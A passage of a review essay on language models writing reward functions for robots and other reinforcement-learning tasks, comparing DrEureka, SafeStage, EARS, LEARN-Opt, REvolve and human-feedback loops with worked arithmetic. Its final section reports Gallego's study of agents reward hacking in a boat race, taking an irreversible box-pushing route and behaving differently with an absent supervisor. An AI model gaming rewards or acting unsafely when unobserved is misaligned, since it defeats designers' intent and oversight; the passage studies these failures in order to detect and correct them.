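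Xue and colleagues found that the trained policies were much less safe without the clause, and also when the clause stayed but the model got no feedback on its drafts. The general wording therefore helped, but the people who chose the range of 10% to 30% determined how cautious the code became. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as o4-mini, while DeepSeek R1 produced less safe policies.

This caution lowered the reward as well as the cost. In the main version of the full system, which also uses a learned simulator to generate unsafe examples, the average cost over 17 tasks fell from 10.70 to 0.60. The average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest rewards in the training data.

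In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared general and specific safety wording. They tested four robot policies that take written instructions directly, so no reward code was involved. In one of the 97 simulated tasks, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle rests on the can. The general wording adds a request to complete the task safely and avoid unnecessary hazards. The specific wording says that the can supports the bottle and the robot must move the bottle first.

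| Instruction | Completed the task | Completed it safely |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 33.7% | 9.8% |
| With general safety wording | 33.7% | 10.1% |
| With specific safety wording | 22.0% | 5.9% |

General wording made almost no difference, and specific wording made things worse. The second finding seems to conflict with the running robot example, where specific requirements probably helped. The likely explanation is that these policies are much worse than GPT-4 at following complicated instructions. A model that writes a reward only has to turn "level torso" into a formula, and training then works out the movements, whereas Luo and colleagues' policies have to interpret the warning and act on it at once. Their result is a reason to expect little from general safety wording, but it is weak evidence about specific wording in reward descriptions.

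### Taking the numbers from recorded movement

In DrEureka, a person supplied the torso height of 0.34 metres. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, take such numbers from recordings of expert controllers. They give GPT-5.5 or Qwen 3.6 a description of the task, and the model proposes conditions, such as a maximum tilt or a minimum height, with the numbers left blank. The system fills in the numbers from the recordings and drops any condition that the recorded robot violates more than half the time.

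This removes some of the guesswork, and the final reward shows how well the robot meets each condition. However, the conditions didn't guarantee natural movement. When the prompt specified no gait, a simulated four-legged robot trained with GPT-5.5's conditions kept to all nine test speeds without falling, but at the slowest speed it moved its legs rapidly and bounced up and down. The same problem occurred when GPT-5.5 wrote the reward code directly. As with Eureka's score for the Go1, the measure of success did not reveal the problem.

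Atasever and colleagues then specified a gait (walking trot, trot or bound) for each range of speeds. The table shows how many of the nine test speeds the robot succeeded at.

| Source of the reward | Kept to speed, no gait specified | Kept to speed, gait specified | Used the specified gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's conditions | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6's conditions | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5's reward code | 9 | 6 | 3 |

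Asking for a natural gait helped Qwen's robot keep to the target speed but made both of GPT-5.5's robots fail at the three highest speeds. None of the three robots used the right gait at every speed. Conditions that Atasever and colleagues wrote by hand in earlier work succeeded on both speed and gait at all nine speeds. These results are from simulation, so it is unclear which robots would walk well on real ground.

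In *MimicAgent*, Nayak, Parameswaran and colleagues (2026) reward a four-legged robot for following a reference motion instead of describing natural movement in the reward. Coding agents write a rough version of that motion from a prompt. The paper found that Eureka struggled across different skills and robot bodies, and argues that language models are better at producing an example of a movement than a reward for it. With Claude Fable 5.1, 87% of prompts gave a motion that matched the request. A reference motion already includes the torso's height and tilt at every moment, so nobody has to remember to ask for them. It probably doesn't include forces, so a torque limit would still need its own term.

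## Whether a longer description gives a better reward

DrEureka's safety clause seems to have worked because it was specific, down to a torso height in metres. A longer description might therefore fix underspecification by stating every goal, every outcome to avoid, and the rate at which one goal may be traded for another. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested how well this works with a language model in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*.

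The experiments used three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. Each task had two target rewards that earlier researchers had written in code. The target stands in for the author's intent, so researchers can calculate how closely a generated reward matches it.

Gemini 3 wrote the rewards from a brief statement of the task and a list of the variables it could use. In one condition it received nothing else. In another it also received a "realistic" description, similar to what a careful person could write, of the outcomes to aim for, the outcomes to avoid and how to balance them. The most precise condition replaced this with a "privileged" description, which included exchange rates between the goals. A separate language model wrote the realistic descriptions from a summary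 of the target and the privileged ones from the target's code, so both kinds might differ considerably from what real authors would write.

More detailed descriptions weren't always longer. For one pandemic target, the realistic description has about 300 words, while the more detailed privileged one has fewer than 200.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored each reward as Gemini 3 first wrote it. Rounds of training and feedback like Eureka's might have corrected some mistakes, but they require a simulator and a fitness function that already measures the right things, and someone who has only a written task description lacks both.

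### Measuring how well two rewards agree

The score was the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced. A trajectory is the record of one run. The coefficient takes a set of runs, ranks them by their total under each of two rewards, and compares the rankings pair by pair:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

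P is the number of pairs that both rewards put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under one reward, and Y is the number that tie only under the other. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Multiplying a reward by 10 doesn't change the result, and it shouldn't, because the best policy stays the same.

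The coefficient can also compare a reward with a person's ranking instead of a second reward. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe car trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it below a car that always arrives safely but above a parked one. Suppose a passenger would rather stay at home than ride in it, but otherwise ranks the options as the reward does. The three outcomes and the risky car make four options, or six pairs. The two rankings match on five pairs and differ on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

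The coefficient depends on which runs are compared. The delivery robot's reward, for example, was its speed v, while the reward's author valued a run at v − 0.2v³. For runs at speeds of 0, 1 and 1.29, reward and value give the same ranking, so the coefficient is 1. Adding runs at speeds of 2 and 3 lowers it to −0.2.

For each target reward, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared 500 runs recorded while training a policy on that reward. Such runs are unlikely to include the odd behaviour that a wrong reward would produce. The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight, although training depends most on the highest-ranked runs. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that something is wrong with a reward than a high score is that the reward is safe to train on.

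### Where detail helped and where it didn't

The table shows the average coefficient over three repetitions, each with freshly generated text and code.

| Target reward | Realistic description | Privileged description |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a political penalty | −0.37 | −0.14 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Insulin, for the patient's health | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Insulin, for the lowest cost | 0.79 | 0.84 |
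| Traffic, for speed, safe gaps and comfort | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Traffic, for speed alone | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The largest improvement was on the cost of insulin treatment, where Gemini 3 scored −0.20 without a description. This target subtracts 0.32 points for each unit of insulin, about 0.13 for each step with dangerously low blood sugar, and an enormous amount if the patient dies, but nothing for high blood sugar. A model told only to manage a diabetic patient's insulin will probably treat health as the goal, as most people would, and penalise high blood sugar. The realistic description corrected this by naming cost as the goal. The privileged description also gave the relative size of the penalties, with one unit of insulin equal to about 2.5 steps of low blood sugar, but this added only 0.05 to the score.

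More detail also raised the score when the target was traffic speed alone, from 0.67 with no description to 0.94 and then 1.00. That target is the average speed of all vehicles, so one sentence can describe it completely and there is nothing to trade off.

On the patient's health, the scores were 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic description and 0.21 with the privileged one. These scores are indistinguishable because the standard errors range from 0.17 to 0.29. For the pandemic target with a political penalty, the score was −0.08 without a description, and neither description raised it above zero. Three repetitions are too few to conclude that the descriptions made the result worse, but the descriptions clearly didn't solve the problem.

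Descriptions seem to work well for telling a model which goal to pursue, especially an unusual goal it would miss by default. They worked much less well when the target combined several goals at particular rates.

### One penalty in the pandemic reward

The two pandemic targets differ by a single term, so they show how much damage one badly conveyed requirement can do. The policy chooses among five stages of restrictions, from 0 (none) to 4 (the strictest), and can move up or down one stage at a time. A run has 192 steps. At each step, the longer target gives

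−10C − 10T − 0.1 × (s/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × (change in stage)

Here C is the fraction of the population that is critically ill, s is the stage, and T is a political penalty for tightening the rules when hardly anyone is ill. T is zero unless the stage has just gone up while fewer than 0.5% of people were infected, critically ill or dead. In that case, if i is the percentage who were,

T = ((0.5 − i)/0.5)²

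The usual trade-off is between illness and restrictions. Stage 2 lowers the reward by about 0.035 points per step and stage 3 by about 0.065, so moving from stage 2 to stage 3 lowers it by about 0.03 per step. A rise of 0.3 percentage points in the share of people who are critically ill lowers it by the same amount.

The political penalty is much larger. Tightening by one stage subtracts 2.5 points if i is 0.25, and 10 points if nobody is ill. Ten points is a hundred times the penalty for a step at the strictest stage, and more than the roughly 5.7 points lost by spending the entire run at stage 3 instead of stage 2.

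Suppose one government goes up three stages at the start, when almost nobody is infected, and keeps critical illness at an average of 0.1%. Another waits until infections pass 0.5%, and averages 0.5% critically ill. If we count both as spending the whole run at stage 3, each loses about 12 points for that. The early government loses about 2 more points for illness, and the late one about 10. Without the political penalty, acting early is better, with a total loss of 14 points against 22. With the penalty, acting early loses about 44 points, and waiting is far better.

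The description would have to convey the size of that penalty. Under the realistic description, the policy should be "very hesitant" to increase restrictions while infections are low, the public feels the burden of new rules more when it sees no threat, and low critical illness is the primary goal. A reward writer might reasonably read this as a penalty of 1 point per move, which is already ten times the penalty for the strictest stage. Three early moves would then add 3 points, and the early government would still rank higher, losing 17 points against 22. The order changes only when the penalty exceeds about 2.6 points per move, and the phrase "very hesitant" doesn't indicate whether to set it at 1, 2.6 or 10.

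The privileged description does give the rates. An increase of 0.01 in the proportion critically ill counts as much as one unit of stage severity, and one unit of the political penalty counts as much as the whole population being critically ill. Gemini 3's rewards still scored −0.14. This may be partly because even this description leaves out the 0.5% threshold and the squared formula, and refers only to infection rates that are "negligible or very low".

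Those gaps can't account for the result on the other pandemic target, which has no political penalty. For that target, the privileged description fixes the relative weight of all three terms and omits only the exact curve connecting stages 0 to 4. Someone who did the arithmetic and guessed a straight line would rank most runs similarly, but Gemini 3 averaged 0.58, with a standard error of 0.19. At least some of the loss therefore occurred when the model turned the description into a reward, since the description already included the author's trade-offs.

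Few people could write the privileged version anyway, because they would need to know how much of one goal they would trade for another. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested how well specialists do this. They gave 11 reinforcement learning practitioners the eight terms of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft and asked them only to choose the weights, using 15 pairs of video clips that showed which landings an expert preferred. Policies trained with the weights chosen by five of the practitioners landed on the pad 20% of the time. The other six practitioners could see the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for each attempt, and their policies landed on the pad 63% of the time, but they changed their weights 44 times on average. The groups are small, but the results still show that choosing weights is hard, even for specialists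 who start with the right terms.

### Asking the model to compare outcomes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a method called EARS, which uses the same descriptions. It gets the weights from a series of choices between imagined outcomes and never asks the model to state a weight.

EARS begins with a scripted conversation between two copies of Gemini 3, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They list objectives that people might have, drop those that the available variables can't measure, and write a short Python function for each of the rest. For the pandemic, these functions might measure the share of people critically ill and the severity of the rules. The model also estimates how low and how high each measure's total could be over a run.

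EARS then generates outcomes by picking totals at random within those ranges. It doesn't use a simulator, and some of the outcomes may be physically impossible. It presents the outcomes in pairs that differ in at most two measures, so that each question is a simple trade-off. Gemini 3 reads the description and answers each question three times, and EARS uses the majority answer.

Suppose we ask the model whether to accept lockdown rules that are 0.3 units more severe, on a scale from 0 to 1, in return for 0.5 percentage points less critical illness. If it accepts, one point of critical illness must be worth more than 0.6 units of severity. If it refuses the same increase for a reduction of only 0.2 points, one point must be worth less than 1.5 units. In the pandemic targets, one point is worth exactly 1 unit. EARS looks for the pair on which the weights that still fit the answers give the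 most different results, so each new answer narrows the range as far as possible. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds weights that satisfy all the answers.

The next table compares the two methods when both used the privileged descriptions.

| Target reward | Gemini 3 writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a political penalty | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
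| Insulin, for the patient's health | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, for the lowest cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, for speed, safe gaps and comfort | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, for speed alone | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The improvement on the patient's health is striking because that description seems likely to cause a mistake. The target's penalty for blood sugar is zero at about 139 milligrams per decilitre. A reading of 100, which is ordinary in a healthy person, is penalised 5.7 points per step, almost as much as the 6.8 for a reading of 200. Neither description gives the figure of 139, and the goal in the realistic one is levels like those a healthy pancreas would maintain. EARS nevertheless scored 0.85 from the realistic text, compared with 0.27 when Gemini 3 wrote the reward directly. The description therefore held enough information to rank the runs well, but the directly prompted reward did not capture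 it.

With EARS, the exchange rates in the privileged descriptions made little difference on four of the six targets. The score rose from 0.89 with the realistic description to 0.95 with the privileged one for insulin cost, and from 0.95 to 0.97 for traffic speed. For the patient's health and the pandemic without a political penalty, the two descriptions did about equally well. On these four targets, a better method of reading an ordinary description helped more than a more exact description did.

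On the pandemic target with a political penalty, by contrast, EARS scored −0.43 from the realistic text and 0.32 from the privileged one. This would make sense if "very hesitant" doesn't convey the size of the penalty, however the model is prompted. On the traffic target that combines speed, gaps and comfort, the score rose from −0.03 to 0.20, but the standard errors of 0.14 and 0.20 are too large to rule out chance.

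However, EARS changes both how the model chooses the terms and how it sets the weights, and the experiment doesn't separate the two, so either could be responsible for the gains. The choice of terms clearly matters. A version that skipped the conversation, used the simulator's raw variables and answered the questions using the target reward scored 0.07 on insulin cost, compared with 0.71 with the designed measures.

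When both had the realistic description, EARS did worse than direct prompting on the traffic target that combines speed, gaps and comfort, scoring −0.03 against 0.27. One possible reason is that the target gives a step with a collision a score of 0, while a step of bad driving without a collision can score less than 0. For example, if the traffic earns 0.5 points for speed, ten self-driving cars each follow half a second behind the vehicle ahead, and their average acceleration is 0.3, the step scores 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.2. The realistic description calls safety "the absolute baseline", so a model that answers questions based on it will presumably always choose the outcome without a crash, even when the target scores the crash higher. If this is the explanation, EARS followed the description, and the problem is in how the target scores crashes.

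Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran EARS with answers from the target reward instead of from Gemini 3. On the pandemic target with a political penalty, 2,000 somewhat noisy answers gave a coefficient of 0.73, compared with 0.32 when EARS used the privileged text. The 0.73 is probably too high, so the difference probably overstates how much the text failed to convey. The target can score only real steps, and imagined outcomes have none, so they fitted a substitute to the target's ranking of a set of runs. They later calculated the coefficient on those same runs, which means the answers already contained information about the test.

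When the model answers the questions, EARS adds no information to the author's task description. If the description is vague, the model's defaults still determine the choice between more illness and more restrictions, now through many small answers. The author can read the resulting reward, which is a short list of measures with one weight each, and could in principle answer the questions instead of the model, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge outcomes that could never happen. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) similarly takes the objectives and measures from the task description and the weights from stated preferences.

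### A shorter description of a walking robot

Extra detail may have done harm in one case reported by Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, whereas the insulin and traffic results suggest that it is at worst useless. They have language models design an entire training problem: what the robot observes, which actions it can take, the reward, and the conditions that end a run. Their own system, ARPG, does this in a fixed order and checks parts of the design along the way. They compared it with the coding agents Codex and Claude Code and with single answers from two language models.

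For one task, making a simulated humanoid walk forward, Je-Gal and colleagues tried a detailed description and a short one ten times each. The short one gave no explicit objectives, constraints or variables for the reward. An attempt counted as a modelling success if the trained policy did the task, or if the design met every item on a checklist. A researcher applied the checklist without knowing which system had produced each design. Among other things, the checklist required that the reward directly encourage forward movement, that a run last between 16 and 20 seconds, and that a recoverable stumble not end the run.

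| System | Successes, detailed description | Successes, short description |
|---|---|---|
| ARPG | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Codex | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemini 3, single answer | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2, single answer | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Code | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Codex did much better with the short description, while GPT-5.2 went from one success to none. A difference of one attempt means very little. ARPG's change also means very little, and ARPG ran on an older model in the short test. The change for Codex is stronger evidence of an effect. If the description had no effect, a gap that large would appear about one time in fifty for a single system, but testing five systems made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap.

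Je-Gal and colleagues suggest that the short text let Codex rely on general knowledge of how robots walk, while the long one added constraints and distractions. Models writing ordinary text also follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt contains many. The choice of task matters too, because a walking humanoid is a standard exercise and the checklist describes a fairly conventional version of it. A system that ignores what the author asked for and copies the convention should therefore do well. The same approach would fail on the insulin target that values low cost, where Gemini 3 scored below zero until it was given a description of what the author wanted.

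Some of the failed designs show how a reward can contain every reasonable requirement and still defeat its purpose. One of Claude Code's rewards for the humanoid gives

3.5 × tanh(speed) × upright × heading + 1.0 × upright + 0.8 × heading + 0.5 × height

and then subtracts penalties for hopping, a low body and falling. (The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1.) Suppose that the measures for posture, heading and height each run from 0 to 1. A robot that stands perfectly still and straight earns 2.3 points per step. One that lurches forward at 0.5 metres per second, with all three measures at a half, earns about 1.6 before penalties. A robot that walks well at that speed would earn 3.9, but a beginner has to lurch before it can walk, and this reward teaches it to stand still. Claude Code failed with the short description as well, so a long text isn't the only way to arrive at such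 a reward.

Je-Gal and colleagues found a similar problem with ARPG. Even when a design was valid and its code ran, training sometimes failed because the weights were badly balanced. They describe these weights as "only weakly constrained by natural language descriptions".

ARPG rechecks any part of a design when its models report low confidence in it. With the short description, it most often rechecked the objective and the variables needed to measure progress towards it. It rechecked physical limits less often, because the models can work those out from the robot's specification. An author who is willing to add only a few sentences would probably do best to use them to explain what counts as success.

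## Whether testing the reward reveals what was left out

An author who can't write a complete description could test the reward and correct whatever goes wrong. But a test can reveal a missing requirement only if it uses information about the author's intent that the description lacks. Somebody has to supply that information, for instance by writing a separate score or watching the trained robot.

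### Scores written by people

People supplied the fitness functions that Eureka uses to select rewards. For the task "To open the cabinet door", the function counts a success once the door has opened by more than 0.39. The task description doesn't mention that threshold, but the search favours rewards that lead the robot to reach it, so it affects what the robot learns.

A separate score can even correct a faulty description. In Eureka's benchmark, DoorOpenInward is described as closing an open door, but its fitness function requires the door's handle distance to be above 0.5. DoorCloseInward has the opposite description and the opposite condition. The two descriptions seem to be swapped. GPT-4 therefore receives a task name and a description that contradict each other, and the fitness function determines which one the reward should follow.

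The score adds only what its writers chose to measure, though, which is sometimes less than the task description requires. One description tells a pair of robot hands to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The fitness function checks only whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, so hands that hold the kettle there without tipping it would pass. DrEureka's fitness functions have a similar weakness because they don't measure torque or posture.

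Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that relying on such a score is circular, because anyone who can write a good fitness function could arguably write a good reward just as easily. This seems too strong for the cabinet task, where checking whether the door is open takes one line of code but a reward that teaches a robot to open it takes far more. The objection applies better to driving, where most of the work is deciding what counts as good driving.

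Their own driving score is an example. The task description asks for smooth driving without crashes, near the middle of the road, at 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second. The fitness function gives −1 for a collision and otherwise averages a speed score and a position score. The speed score is perfect from 8 to 11.5 metres per second, and the position score is perfect within half a metre of the planned route. Neither score measures smoothness, so a car that swerves constantly within that half metre at 10 metres per second gets full marks, although the description explicitly rules this out.

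### Scores a model writes from the description

Many authors have no fitness function and may want a language model to write that too. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that does this from a one-sentence objective and a plain-English description of what the robot can observe and do.

In LEARN-Opt, a language model writes eight reward functions, and the system trains a policy with each and records the robot's movements as a table of numbers. The model then reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a metric, and writes Python code that computes it and ranks the policies. The system repeats this step to get three separate ranking programs. Each program selects one reward, and the majority decides. The winning reward and its scores go back to the model, which writes eight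 variations. This continues for five rounds, with the same three ranking programs used throughout.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran the system ten times on each of five tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They also ran a version that used human-written metrics instead of the model's own. The table shows how the final rewards performed on the human-written metrics in training runs with random seeds that the search had not used. Lower is better in the first two rows, and higher is better in the rest.

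| Task and human metric | Benchmark's original reward | LEARN-Opt, average of ten | With human metrics, average of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, squared angle error | 0.0048 | 0.0056 | 0.0069 | 0.0034 |
| Hovering, distance from target | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged "ant", forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 7.01 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 4.53 | 5.42 |
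| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The average LEARN-Opt reward did worse than the original on all five tasks, and so did Eureka's average when Cardenoso and Caarls ran it with the same human metrics. They conclude that reward generation varies so much that a user has to run it many times and keep the best result, which beat the original on four tasks.

That advice is awkward for a system meant to work without human metrics, because Cardenoso and Caarls used those metrics to identify the best of the ten. A user without a human metric would need another way to choose. The three ranking programs might provide one, but the ten-run results don't show whether they would.

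Human metrics helped most with the ant and the hovering quadcopter, mainly by preventing bad runs. For the ant, the standard deviation across runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The objective was to "make the ant run forward as fast as possible", and the human metric was average forward speed, which that sentence already specified. The model-written metrics were apparently just less reliable at selecting for speed.

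Cardenoso and Caarls also checked how often the ranking programs and the human metric picked the same winner in 150 sets of trained policies. Agreement rose as they added programs, with little gain beyond three. It fell when each program used more metrics, possibly because the extra metrics measured qualities, such as steadiness, that a human metric based only on speed leaves out. If so, some of the disagreement might have led to choices closer to what a person would want.

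### What a score from the same text can catch

A model-written metric can catch errors in translating the description into a reward. It can't distinguish between two intents that fit the description equally well, because the model that writes the metric has no more information about the description's author than the model that wrote the reward.

This can be stated with Bayes' rule. Let D be the description, M the metric written from it, and A and B two things the author might want. The model sees D but not the author's mind, so it is equally likely to write M whether the author wants A or B. The metric therefore leaves the odds unchanged:

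P(A | D, M) / P(B | D, M) = P(A | D) / P(B | D)

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking a robot to open a cabinet without specifying whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door. Pulling the handle is less likely to damage the cabinet and the robot. Suppose the model's metric is how far the door opens, and three rewards produce the following behaviour (the distances are invented).

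| Behaviour | Opening | An author who wants no damage | An author whose handle is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the door shut, because of a sign error in the reward | 0 m | Rejects | Rejects |
| Pulls the handle | 0.40 m | Accepts | Rejects |
| Pulls the edge | 0.42 m | Rejects | Accepts |

The metric exposes the sign error immediately, but it then selects the robot that pulls the edge, which suits only the second author. A more careful model might add a term for touching the handle, and the metric would then suit only the first. Because both authors typed the same sentence, they get the same metric, and the model's prior about what people usually want determines which of them is satisfied.

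Eureka's threshold for an open cabinet door is 0.39, while Cardenoso and Caarls use 0.35 for nearly the same task description. A door that stops at 0.37 passes the second test but fails the first, and nothing in the wording "Open the cabinet door" determines which threshold is right.

Testing the reward against a second attempt can still help if the model's prior covers the missing requirement. Suppose the model includes that requirement only 70% of the time. A single reward omits it 30% of the time, but if the metric is an independent attempt, both omit it only 9% of the time. When the metric includes the requirement, it can favour any candidate rewards that do too. This benefit disappears if the model never produces the requirement, just as agreement among samples is no evidence about an interpretation that the model never produces. A second model from another developer might miss different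 requirements, but it would still have no information about the loose handle.

### What people notice when they watch

Ma and colleagues tested human feedback on the task of making the humanoid run as fast as possible. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and a person's written comment replaced the automatic training summary. The first reward increased with forward speed and penalised energy use, falling, and joints at their limits.

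| Round | What the person reported | GPT-4's next change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot moves in squat jumps | Rewards alternating legs and an upright torso, and penalises jumping |
| 2 | It walks like a duck, with its torso very low | Doubles the reward for an upright torso, and adds a reward for height and a penalty for a low torso |
| 3 | It hops on one foot | Penalises uneven use of the legs and fast rotation |
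| 4 | The penalty for a low torso has disappeared from the reward | Restores the penalty |

The description already ruled out squat jumping and hopping, which aren't running, so a careful check against the text might have caught them. In the duck walk, however, the legs alternated as requested, and nothing in the text ruled out a low torso. Only someone who had seen that gait would think to mention torso height, and each correction was followed by another odd gait that nobody had predicted.

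Watching the robot is also useful when nobody understands the code. GPT-4's jumping penalty was supposed to detect feet leaving the ground, but it read the forces at two joints, judging by the order of the observations in the simulator's code. If it had worked as intended, it would have discouraged real running, in which both feet briefly leave the ground. The person mentioned neither problem and only described what the robot did next.

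The fourth comment was about a missing line of code, so it could not have come from watching a video. In the previous revision, GPT-4 had deleted the penalty for a low torso and the reward for height. The person noticed that the torso penalty was gone and asked for it back, but did not mention the height reward in any comment, and it stayed out.

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the robot trained with this feedback and one of the robot trained with Eureka's best automatic reward. Fifteen students preferred the robot trained with feedback, even though it ran at 5.58 and the other ran at 7.53. If the students had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 25. The fitness function would rank the faster robot higher, as would a literal reading of "as fast as possible".

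The study is small, with one video per robot, and it measures what onlookers like rather than what the person who wrote the description wanted. Someone preparing for a robot race might well side with the five who chose the faster robot. Still, the study is direct evidence that a score can agree perfectly with a description and miss something most people care about.

Xie and colleagues built a similar loop in which the user sees a video of the trained robot and a graph of its progress, but not the code. They played the user themselves. In one task they told the simulated ant to "lie down". After seeing the result, they added that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and after retraining the ant lay the right way up. Both versions would probably have passed a metric such as torso height. The researchers may not have put their preference into words until they saw the ant lie down the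 wrong way.

In the other feedback experiment, the task was to stack one cube on another, and the early rewards failed to teach it reliably. Two rounds of comments raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when GPT-4's first reward was modelled on an expert's example for another task. The improvement was smaller when GPT-4 started without an example. The comments helped GPT-4 teach a goal that was already clear, so only the ant experiment is evidence that watching the trained behaviour reveals intent missing from the task description.

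### Using people's judgement as the score

In both of these loops, people comment on one behaviour at a time. Hazra and colleagues instead use human judgement to decide which rewards to keep. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 writes 16 rewards by changing one part of an earlier reward or combining parts of two. Ten people then each compare 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second videos, choosing the better video in each pair or calling a tie, for a total of 1,400 comparisons across all generations.

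An Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, turns these choices into a fitness score. Every policy starts at 1500. The expected result for policy A against policy B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

and after each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E), where a win is 1, a tie is 0.5 and a loss is 0. Beating an equally rated policy therefore adds 16 points, and beating a stronger one adds more. The evaluators don't have to define good driving. They only have to recognise it.

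For the final comparison, new evaluators judged the best car from each method, along with a human driver.

| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1586 |
| REvolve, human judgement | 1575 |
| REvolve, hand-written fitness function | 1529 |
| Eureka, human judgement | 1499 |
| Eureka, hand-written fitness function | 1411 |
| Reward designed by an expert | 1397 |

By the Elo formula, people would choose the human-judged REvolve car over the one the fitness function selected about 57% of the time. The same comparison for Eureka gives 62%. The advantage is modest, but the real preference may be stronger because Elo ratings stay close to 1500 when there are few comparisons.

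The human-judged car also scored higher on the hand-written fitness function, even though the automatic version was selected directly to maximise it. This suggests that human judgement did more than add missing requirements. The evaluators also ticked boxes for aspects of the driving that were good or needed work, and GPT-4 received these comments when revising a reward. In the automatic version, it received training statistics instead. Because the two versions differed in both the score and the feedback, either could explain the improvement. The tick boxes also gave evaluators no way to report a problem or strength that wasn't listed.

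A car can be rated almost as highly as a human driver even if its reward leaves out a requirement, because half-minute clips will rarely show a requirement that matters only once in a few hundred runs. Hazra and colleagues also used the winning reward to train a new car in a busier setting, where several other cars were manoeuvring. The car lasted 135 steps out of 1,000 on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000. They suspect that the car's vision system failed to detect oncoming traffic, in which case the reward may not be at fault.

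Human judgement is also slow to collect, because each generation of driving policies took about 50 hours to train on 16 high-end graphics processors before anyone could watch a video. An author with one robot and an afternoon to work is more likely to manage giving four comments, as in Ma and colleagues' study.

### Learning from warnings

People can sometimes tell that something has gone wrong without being able to explain the rule it broke. Gallego's May 2026 workshop paper, *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tests how much a language model can learn from such warnings. In the paper's method, EPO-Safe, the language model plans the actions itself and learns a short list of rules in plain English. The method doesn't train a policy or write a reward.

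The model starts with the instruction "Navigate to the target efficiently" and plans a route through a small grid. A separate program, the oracle, checks each step against a hidden safety score and flags the dangerous ones. The model receives the flags but not the reasons for them. After three attempts, it reviews the results and writes up to ten rules, which replace the old ones in its prompt. The process runs for three rounds.

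In one grid, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. Taking that route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 on the hidden score. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways and earns 43 on both. The model keeps taking the direct route without warnings. When given warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote after one round that entering the box's square from the north was dangerous and entering from the west was safe. The instruction doesn't mention the box, so the warning on that step supplied information about intent that the instruction lacked.

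Gallego ran five grids three times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. By the last round, the median number of warnings was zero in all five grids for Claude and in at least four for Gemini. The models usually found safe behaviour within one or two rounds. Results were similar in five written scenarios, including a database migration and a compliance review. A single warning per attempt worked about as well as one per step.

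The paper gives two different hidden scores for Claude in a grid where a supervisor is present only half the time. The text reports 41, the value of the safe route, but the table of final results reports a median of 25, with runs ranging from 17 to 41.

Gallego also argues that reviewing results without warnings makes behaviour worse. In a boat race, Claude began with a safe route and a hidden score of 20. After two rounds of reflecting only on visible reward, its hidden score had fallen to −10. Gallego calls this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't want. However, the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the agent was failing at the stated goal too. After every attempt, the prompt also said there had been "No safety warnings", even when there had been danger. This is a harsher test than withholding the warnings, and the false reassurance may explain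 part of the decline.

Real warnings would contain mistakes, so Gallego added false alarms. When half of all safe steps produced one, the hidden score fell by 15% on average. The score didn't change in two grids, but it fell by 59% in the grid with the absent supervisor. The model could often discard a false alarm because it didn't recur at the same place in other attempts. Gallego did not test missed warnings and expects them to be worse, since comparing attempts can't recover a danger that was never flagged.

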